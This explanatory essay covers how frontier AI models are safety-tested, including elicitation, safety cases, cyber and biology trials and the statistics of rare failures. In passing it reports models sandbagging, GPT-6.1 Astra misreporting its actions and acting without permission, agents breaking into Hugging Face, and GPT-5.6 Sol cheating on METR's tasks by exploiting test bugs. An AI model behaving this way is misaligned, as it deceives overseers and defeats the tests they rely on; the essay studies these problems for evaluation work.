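# Safety checks on frontier AI models and the pressure to make them stricter

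## What a frontier AI safety check consists of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that build these models test them before release, and increasingly before their own staff use them. A safety check is a test or review whose result should decide whether, and under what conditions, a model may go on to further training, use or release. Developers need these checks because a model's abilities come from training, and nobody can tell from the design what the finished model will be able to do. Most checks test for a short list of dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, AI research that runs without people, and deception that undermines human control.

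### From training to release

Suppose a developer is building its next flagship model. In pretraining, it feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In internal deployment, the company's employees start using the model for real work, often well before the last stage, release to customers.

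Checks can happen at any of these points, and even before training starts. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among the developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some of them choose which training runs to scrutinise. They look at the planned computing power, the expected jump in ability, and any specialised data, such as biological sequences. During the run they can track indicators that take little computing power to measure, such as how well the partly trained model predicts scientific text. A sharp jump may lead them to tighten security for the rest of training. A surprisingly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

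The next check comes when a model moves from training into use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model advances from one stage to the next. Internal use can also reveal problems that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks produced failures that none of the pre-deployment tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

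Most testing still happens between the end of training and release. The test window, the time evaluators have with a model before someone makes a decision about it, is short. According to the Forum, it lasts days for automated comparisons and up to a couple of weeks for closer work on a model near a danger level.

How early a check has to happen depends on the danger. An amateur who wants help with a weapon usually needs the model to be widely available, so a test shortly before release can catch that risk in time. Checks need to happen earlier for dangers that can arise before release. A model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do harm inside the company, and a state that steals the weights during training could use them without waiting for release.

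### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers make it try its best. The Forum describes three depths of it.

| Assessment | What testers do | What a reassuring result supports | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the new model's scores with those of a model already judged safe enough | The new model adds no danger beyond the old one | Days; mostly automated |
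| Bottleneck | Test for a skill that experts regard as a barrier to serious harm, such as laboratory technique | The barrier still stands | A few days to a couple of weeks near a danger level |
| Threat simulation | Have novices work through a safe stand-in for much of an attack, some with the model and some without | The model adds little to a realistic attempt | Very heavy; often impractical for every model |

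The novice trial is the most direct of these, since the gap between the two groups measures how much the model helped. But it can overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. A small trial can also miss a real effect in the statistical noise.

A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model stop people from misusing it. The tester takes the version that customers will get, with its refusals and filters switched on, and tries to extract instructions that the model should withhold. This adversarial testing is called red-teaming. OpenAI now uses the same method to test protections against the model itself, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break out of their security boundaries, or contact other agents from which they should be isolated.

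An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do on its own, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*) that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and had not taken. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

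These tests cannot replace one another. A model may be harmless because it is incapable, because its filters work, or because it does not tend to misbehave, and each claim needs its own evidence. Capability testers push the model as hard as they can, while alignment testers want to see how it normally behaves, so their tests have to resemble ordinary work. OpenAI likewise concluded from its long-running model that a useful test should match real use in the kind and length of task.

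### Elicitation

Elicitation means using tools, prompting or further training to draw out a model's full ability, so that a test does not understate it. For example, a model that refuses every question in a virology exam scores zero even if it knows the answers.

Testers often keep a copy of the model with most of its refusals trained away, because safety training hides abilities that even an attacker with few resources could recover with a known trick or a little retraining. They give the copy tools such as web access and code execution, try many ways of posing the task, and let it reason for longer. They may also train it further on the skill being tested. They then check whether each failure came from something easy to fix, such as a clumsy prompt or a broken tool, which would be little evidence about the model itself. A failure that persists after every fix is some evidence of a real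 limit in the model's abilities.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers put in roughly as much effort as the relevant adversary could. That is sensible, but results go out of date because people outside the company keep finding better prompts and tools after release, often within months. Developers therefore add a margin for future improvement or set a date for retesting. If a model completes a dangerous task, that largely settles whether it is able to, whereas a failure shows only that the testers' own methods did not get it to succeed.

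### How a result becomes a decision

To check for biological weapons risk, for example, a developer first works with outside experts to write a threat scenario, a description of how harm might come about. One scenario might be a person with basic training who tries to make a pathogen but lacks the hands-on skill. The developer then sets a capability threshold in advance, the level of ability at which a model needs stricter checks or protections. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological weapon. Some companies use more than one level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment at its "High" level, and also during development at its "Critical" level.

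The tests are then run, usually starting with the least expensive comparison and moving to more expensive ones if it doesn't settle the matter. Someone then has to judge the result, which is the least exact step. The threshold is a written description of a real-world condition, but the test yields a percentage, and the Forum counts translating between the two among the hardest parts of the work. One common rule uses expert performance as the marker, so if novices with the model stay well below a trained virologist on the key tasks, the barrier is considered intact. This rule assumes that nobody below expert level poses a serious risk and that the experts named the right barrier. It can also miss combinations, since an attacker might use one model for ideas and another for the practical details after each had passed its own test.

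If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds protections, and under some company policies it then reassesses the remaining risk. The developer finally decides whether to release the model, limit its release or withhold it. A limited release opens the model, or its riskiest functions, only to selected users, such as trusted partners, sometimes with a cap on usage. Many developers separate the people who run the tests from those who decide, so that the testers have no launch deadline of their own. The Forum acknowledges that the decision-makers also have other priorities to balance.

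### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a list of test scores, it explains why those results, on those tests, should be enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The paper puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

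Their worked sketch contains much more than a table of scores. The imagined model has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a set of capability limits. The evidence includes the test reports, the expert consultation that set the limits, and a forecast of how far better tools might raise the model's abilities later. The scope includes an expiry condition, which allows for a year of improvement in tools and prompting and a set amount of extra training. After that, the developer must write a new case.

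No test produces a figure like one in ten million, so the developer has to argue from "the model failed these tasks" to "the risk is that small". Writing that argument down exposes every assumption in it. Buhl and colleagues also insist that the case must explain why following the developer's policy keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that the developer followed it. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice for a real system.

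Professional safety-case writers have criticised the AI version. In Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted the method in 1965, a safety case covers a system from its design until it is taken out of service. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests at the moment of deployment. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the proof. They also warn of "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made. Their objection applies most strongly to inability arguments, which rely on tests of the finished model and so are weakened by any flaw in elicitation. But a case built from the start of training may not work for AI either, because developers understand far less about why their product behaves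 as it does than engineers in older industries do. Even in those industries there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as Buhl and colleagues concede, though most practitioners think they help. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had begun to use safety cases and to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which is part of what the critics want.

### History: July 2023 to January 2025

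The arrangements of these eighteen months set the pattern for later ones, but the rules in force at the end of 2026 are different. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) to carry out internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. An accompanying document limited the promise to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the day, as the think tank CNAS (2023) noted at the time. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

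Meanwhile, companies were writing their own safety policies, an idea that the research organisation METR had proposed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot to September 2023.

President Biden added a legal duty on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of potentially dangerous models to report the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate itself. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reporting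 section did not require a model to achieve any particular result before release.

The order also led to the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a small unit in the Commerce Department. According to the journalist Sanger (2026), it was meant to write standards and test new models before release. Britain built a larger counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, which by 2024 had made safety cases one of its research topics.

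In May 2024, voluntary commitments went further than the American order. Sixteen organisations, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no protection could keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories would set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work towards shared thresholds.

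On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The American institute continued under a new name. The Seoul commitments, which had never depended on the order, remained voluntary.

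## Why more capable models are argued to need stricter checks

The voluntary commitments and the executive order of 2023 and 2024 set stricter checks for more powerful models, measuring power either in computing operations or by what the model could do. The argument for this has three premises. First, a more capable model can cause more harm when something goes wrong. Second, people use capable models more and leave them to work alone for longer, which creates more opportunities for failure. Third, at some level of ability, the developer can no longer rely on the simplest defence, that the model is incapable of doing the harmful thing.

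### The worst outcome grows with ability

Cyberattack is the best-measured case. The AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), tested a model that Anthropic had announced that month. Some tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

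Each puzzle tests only one skill, though, and a real intrusion means chaining dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, the institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts. Finishing the attack matters more than the six-step difference in averages, because it gives the attacker control of the network, whereas getting halfway may achieve little.

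These results were soon out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's May follow-up, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed well above even the faster trend, though nobody could yet tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

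So far, this is evidence of ability rather than actual harm. The simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* adds the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the idea that such a model brings disaster within weeks, but weak evidence about anything rarer. If a model carried a 10% risk of catastrophe per year, three months without one would still be 97% likely. And in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. Still, the sceptics are right that a model's ability determines only the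 most harm it could do. The actual harm depends on who attempts attacks, who defends against them and which protections hold.

Defenders can use the same models, and the institute expects them to gain a lot. Drew Breunig (cited in Willison, 2026) noticed that the institute's attack went better the more tokens (units of text a model processes, which cost money) it spent. He concluded that a system's owner must spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A bank can do that, but a small firm that rarely installs security updates probably won't, and the institute's result covers that kind of target.

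Breunig's argument also implies that the order of access matters. Defenders who get a model some months before everyone else can find and fix flaws first. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview by launching an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. This benefit is a good argument for a staged release, and a developer needs a test to know which models call for one.

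### The novice biology trial

In biology the gap between ability and harm looks wider, and the best evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial placed 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. At random, 76 of them got only the internet, and the other 77 also got the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone, without protocols or instruction, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a safe stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

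Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

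This result is evidence against inferring danger directly from benchmark scores, since the same models scored very well on written biology tests. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and named the wrong reagents, errors that novices may not have known enough to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. It also tested models from mid-2025, used by people with four hours of training in them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. However, the ready-made laboratory and some simplified tasks made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker.

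The trial suggests that in mid-2025, models with high scores on biology tests gave novices at most modest help with lab work. The upper end of the range, a factor of 2.6, would still matter for a weapon that could kill thousands. The results don't show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

### What a new model adds

Another objection is that holding back a new model prevents little harm if open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, already help an attacker about as much. On this view, a check should count marginal risk, meaning the harm that would not have happened without the new model.

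This way of counting is correct. The novice trial already uses it, because its comparison group had the whole internet and the factor of 1.4 is what the models added. The same reasoning justifies the quick relative assessment described earlier, which may well be enough for a model that is behind the leading models.

The objection is weaker for the most capable model. When Mythos Preview first finished the network attack, no other model on the institute's chart had done so. But the chart covers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, none of them open, so it does not show how much Mythos Preview added to what open models could already do. The lead also shrinks quickly. Once GPT-5.5 had caught up on many benchmarks, each company could argue that its own model added little to what the other's already offered.

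A check that allows each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last can also allow a large increase in danger over ten releases. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at, say, the tools available in a given year. But that baseline would no longer match what attackers can get, and the check would eventually block models for abilities that are already widely available. Neither baseline is satisfactory, and a developer that relies on marginal risk should at least say which one it used and measure the alternatives on the same test.

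### More use and less supervision

Even if the worst outcome stayed the same, wider use would make it happen more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That model produces one harmful output a day on average. People now send language models billions of queries a day.

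Angell and colleagues also measured how much a test can miss when it asks for only one answer per request. They gave five openly available models, most of them small, 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around refusals. When they took 10,000 answers per request instead of one, the number of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose 6-fold to 60-fold, depending on the model. For one model, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%. A large population of users can together ask the same question 10,000 times, even though few people would do so alone.

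Autonomy creates more chances for failure in a different way, because one task can contain thousands of actions. Butler and Finelli calculated the effect for flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program handles K inputs per hour, and each fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) takes 100 actions an hour for 20 hours, with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful mistake at each. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 2%, roughly 2,000 times the chance for a single action.

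At the same time, people supervise the models less. Someone who asks a chatbot for a command can read it before running it, whereas an agent runs the command itself. A monitor that stops bad actions would restore some of that protection, but the developer would then have to test the monitor too.

Capable models may also fail less often. Angell and colleagues credit better safety training with a large drop in harmful outputs, and a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do ten times as much work with the same total harm. This is a serious objection to the claim that capable models are more dangerous, but a weaker one to the claim that they need stricter checks, because someone still has to show that the failure rate has fallen that far.

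### Losing the claim that the model cannot do it

If a model is too weak to carry out a network attack, it makes little difference how many people ask it to or whether its refusals hold, so nobody has to measure how often they fail. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case relies on this kind of claim.

Such a claim can become outdated within weeks. In April 2026, no model had completed the AI Security Institute's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which modelled industrial control systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, which the institute cautioned did not necessarily mean it was weak at industrial attacks. A month later, Shah reports, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer whose case relied on the earlier failure would then have needed a new argument.

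Test results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. The institute allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A failure therefore showed only that the model could not complete the task within that limit.

Once a model is able to cause a harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, which usually work but sometimes fail. The developer then has to find out how often the model will cause the harm, which takes many more tests than finding out whether it can.

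### How many clean trials a model needs

Suppose people will use a model N times over some period. Each use fails with probability p, and each failure causes harm s, in whatever unit suits the danger. The expected total harm is N × p × s. If the most that anyone will tolerate is D, then

p ≤ D / (N × s).

Showing that p is this low takes enough clean tests to rule out higher values. If the tests are independent and each fails with probability p, then n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n, so n clean tests put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

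Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in emergency medicine and cites medical researchers who want surgeons to state such a bound for complications they have not yet seen. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software trained by reinforcement learning, uses the exact formula. Showing at 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time takes about 45 runs without a failure.

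Setting 3/n equal to the tolerated failure rate gives the number of clean trials:

n ≈ 3 × N × s / D.

The figures in this table are illustrative. They come from the formula, with a tolerated total harm of D = 10 in every row.

| Case | Uses (N) | Harm per failure (s) | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
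| Starting case | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Ten times the use | 10 million | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Ten times the use, twice the harm | 10 million | 2 | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |

The increases in use and in harm multiply, so the last case needs twenty times as much testing as the starting case. The formula also shows that a limited release helps by lowering N, which reduces the evidence the developer needs before giving the first customers access.

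For comparison, Mythos Preview got ten attempts at each simulated network. If all ten had failed, that would have ruled out only success rates above about 26%. Running 300,000 attempts at the network attack would take 30 trillion tokens if each attempt used the full 100 million. A short chemistry question takes far fewer tokens, so the same number of trials may be feasible for one danger but not for another.

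A model that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has a 5% chance of passing such a test, which requires 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate must be nearly 60 times lower. Testers can make the test easier to pass by deciding beforehand to accept one failure, but they then need about 474,000 trials to be equally confident that the model meets the standard.

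It is debatable whether D should stay fixed. Ten times as much use presumably brings roughly ten times as much benefit, and societies accept more road deaths when people drive more. If the tolerated harm grows in proportion to use, N cancels out, and only greater harm per failure makes the check stricter. I think that is reasonable for ordinary harms such as bad advice, but much less so for a catastrophe, because the victims may never have used the model and twice as much convenience is a poor reason to accept twice the risk of a pandemic.

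Testing alone can't practically show that the risk of a catastrophe is low enough. The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a yearly limit of one in ten million. If each of a million uses a year could cause the catastrophe, the tolerable rate would be one in ten trillion per use, and showing that a model meets it would take about 30 trillion trials without a failure.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long ago. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still take 114 years to produce a failure. Fixing faults as they appeared did not make testing practical either. For one program in their study, the fault-removal model predicted that it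 would take about 340,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed to reach the target. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest".

AI developers have one advantage, since they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and test it much faster than customers use it. Butler and Finelli recognised that this helps, and calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. But they also pointed out that testers must decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking the work of an agent that has run for 20 hours is slow. And if a developer retrains a model after a failure, it is strictly speaking a new model, and the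 count of clean trials should start again.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that uses resemble random draws from the test, but attackers try one approach after another, keep what works and share it. A trick that appears once in a million ordinary conversations may appear in most conversations with attackers. In that case, 300,000 ordinary requests without a failure give almost no assurance against attacks, because the resulting estimate of p applies only to ordinary users.

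*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security company, argues that the value of a test depends on how differently it turns out for a safe model and an unsafe one. An attack that breaks both equally often is useless for telling them apart, however high its success rate. Kaur imagines a skilled attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that campaign fails, the failure provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list of prompts, assuming the unsafe model would fail on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000. The campaign's success rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real red team. But the comparison suggests that a developer facing attackers should spend on better testers before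 more prompts.

Trials also tend to be correlated. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios 300 times each. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the 300,000 results carry only as much information as 1,000, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, far above 1 in 100,000. The choice of scenarios matters a great deal, because a failure rate depends on how the model is used. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models for a rare kind of runaway resource use, and its estimates varied widely with the model and the set of prompts.

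Agents cause a further difficulty because they can resume a harmful task from where they failed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that consist of milestones in a fixed order. Testers start the agent at each milestone in turn and record whether it gets past that milestone. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. The question is how many attempts people can allow it in real use while keeping the chance that it completes the task below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

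The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps all its progress. Both figures are based on the same 40 clean trials. In the first case, the agent needs four successes in a row, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. In the second, it can collect the successes one at a time, so doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about 16 when successes are rare. An agent that saves files and notes between attempts is closer to the second case. Even the figure of 10 is valid only if the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was when testers placed it there, and the tests do not check this.

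Finally, counting the trials in which a model doesn't show an ability is the wrong way to decide whether it has that ability. A model that can do something once in a million tries will almost certainly fail a few hundred tests, and so will a model that can never do it, so the failures hardly help testers tell the two apart. One success that testers can reproduce shows that the model has the ability. Capability evaluations therefore put much more effort into elicitation than into running many trials.

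A modest test is enough for common failures, such as rude or carelessly harmful answers. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model has a given harm rate and that it has half that rate, and calculates how much a clean run, meaning 520 prompts with no harmful answers, should shift the odds towards the lower rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the odds shift by a factor of about 14. If it is 1 in 100,000, they shift by less than half a percent. Even with 100,000 independent trials, which Kaur takes as a practical ceiling, a clean run cannot double the odds once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. The case for bigger tests therefore does not extend to the rarest and worst harms, which need a different kind of evidence because no practical number of prompts would be enough.

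### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

One alternative is to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Plain repeated sampling becomes infeasible at about the rate in the starting case above. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) classes probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as too low to measure feasibly that way. Angell and colleagues reached the same estimates as plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. A reduction of that size would make the starting case much easier to test, but it would do little for a target of one in ten trillion. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which an outside tester may not have.

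In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from test results to a model's behavior after release. They estimate the probability p that each query produces a bad output, even when p is tiny, whereas an ordinary test records only whether a bad output occurred. They then convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to the much larger number of queries that the model will receive after release.

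The researchers tested this on several behaviours, including responses to requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. In a broader set of trials forecasting the single riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method forecast too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they reassure a developer who should be worried.

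This work is useful because it can give a warning before the first failure, which a count of clean trials cannot do. But a forecast is weaker than a bound. It depends heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the test, and it reaches at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. It also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the study's simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, whereas real attackers do. A developer who uses such a forecast to approve a release should therefore require the predicted risk to be at least ten times lower than the risk it is willing to accept, and lower still where it expects determined attackers.

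## Why the same tests show less as models improve

A count of clean trials is only as good as the test behind it, and a test that worked for one generation of models may reveal little about the next. The test may have become too easy. The model may pass by breaking the rules, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Testers may not get a more complicated model to show everything it can do. Short questions, which suited chatbots, are a poor test of a model that people use for long conversations or tasks that take hours.

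### Tests that every model passes

A test is saturated when all the leading models score near the top, so it no longer shows which is more capable. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, calls one of the cyber tests in the model's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) "essentially saturated".

Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose each step up in ability multiplies a model's odds of answering a question correctly by 2.7. One step then raises a weak model's score from 50% to 73%, but a strong model's only from 95% to 98%. On a test of 100 questions, the first gap is about three and a half times its standard error, which is too large to be luck. The second could easily be luck, and testers would need about eight times as many questions to see it as clearly.

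Near-perfect scores are most misleading in relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one. If the old model scored 97% and the new one scores 98%, the new model appears to add almost nothing, even though it could be far better at problems harder than any in the test. A test of a single barrier, such as virology knowledge, fails more safely, because a near-perfect score at least shows the developer that the barrier may be gone.

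A high score may not reflect ability. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network company Cisco, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Cisco built its own cyber benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new models.

Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, a test with 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. Each flaw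 would also stop being a fair test once someone published it and it entered training data. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the money, but it would mean testing a model of unknown ability on software that people depend on.

Anthropic has added exercises with teams of experts to its biology tests. Graders estimated that what teams produced with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it. Scores on this kind of test can still rise a lot, since no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the test needs specialists and graders for every new model, and thezvi complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed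 its decision.

### One model, three measurements

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. A ten-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

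In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending almost entirely on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The model cheated often, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

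An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model solves nearly all the short tasks, and the test has ten long tasks of about 16 hours each. The model solves three of the long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. The last column of the table gives its success rate on the long tasks under each scoring rule, and the other columns give METR's real results.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Long tasks solved in the example |
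|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3 of 10 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3 of 6 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | 7 of 10 |

With three successes out of ten, the success rate has fallen below half by 16 hours, so the horizon must be shorter than that. With seven out of ten, the rate is still above half on the longest tasks available, so the horizon lies somewhere beyond them and the estimate depends on how far the testers extend the curve. Leaving out the cheating gives a rate of exactly half, but from only six tasks. In METR's real data, leaving out the cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no results, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

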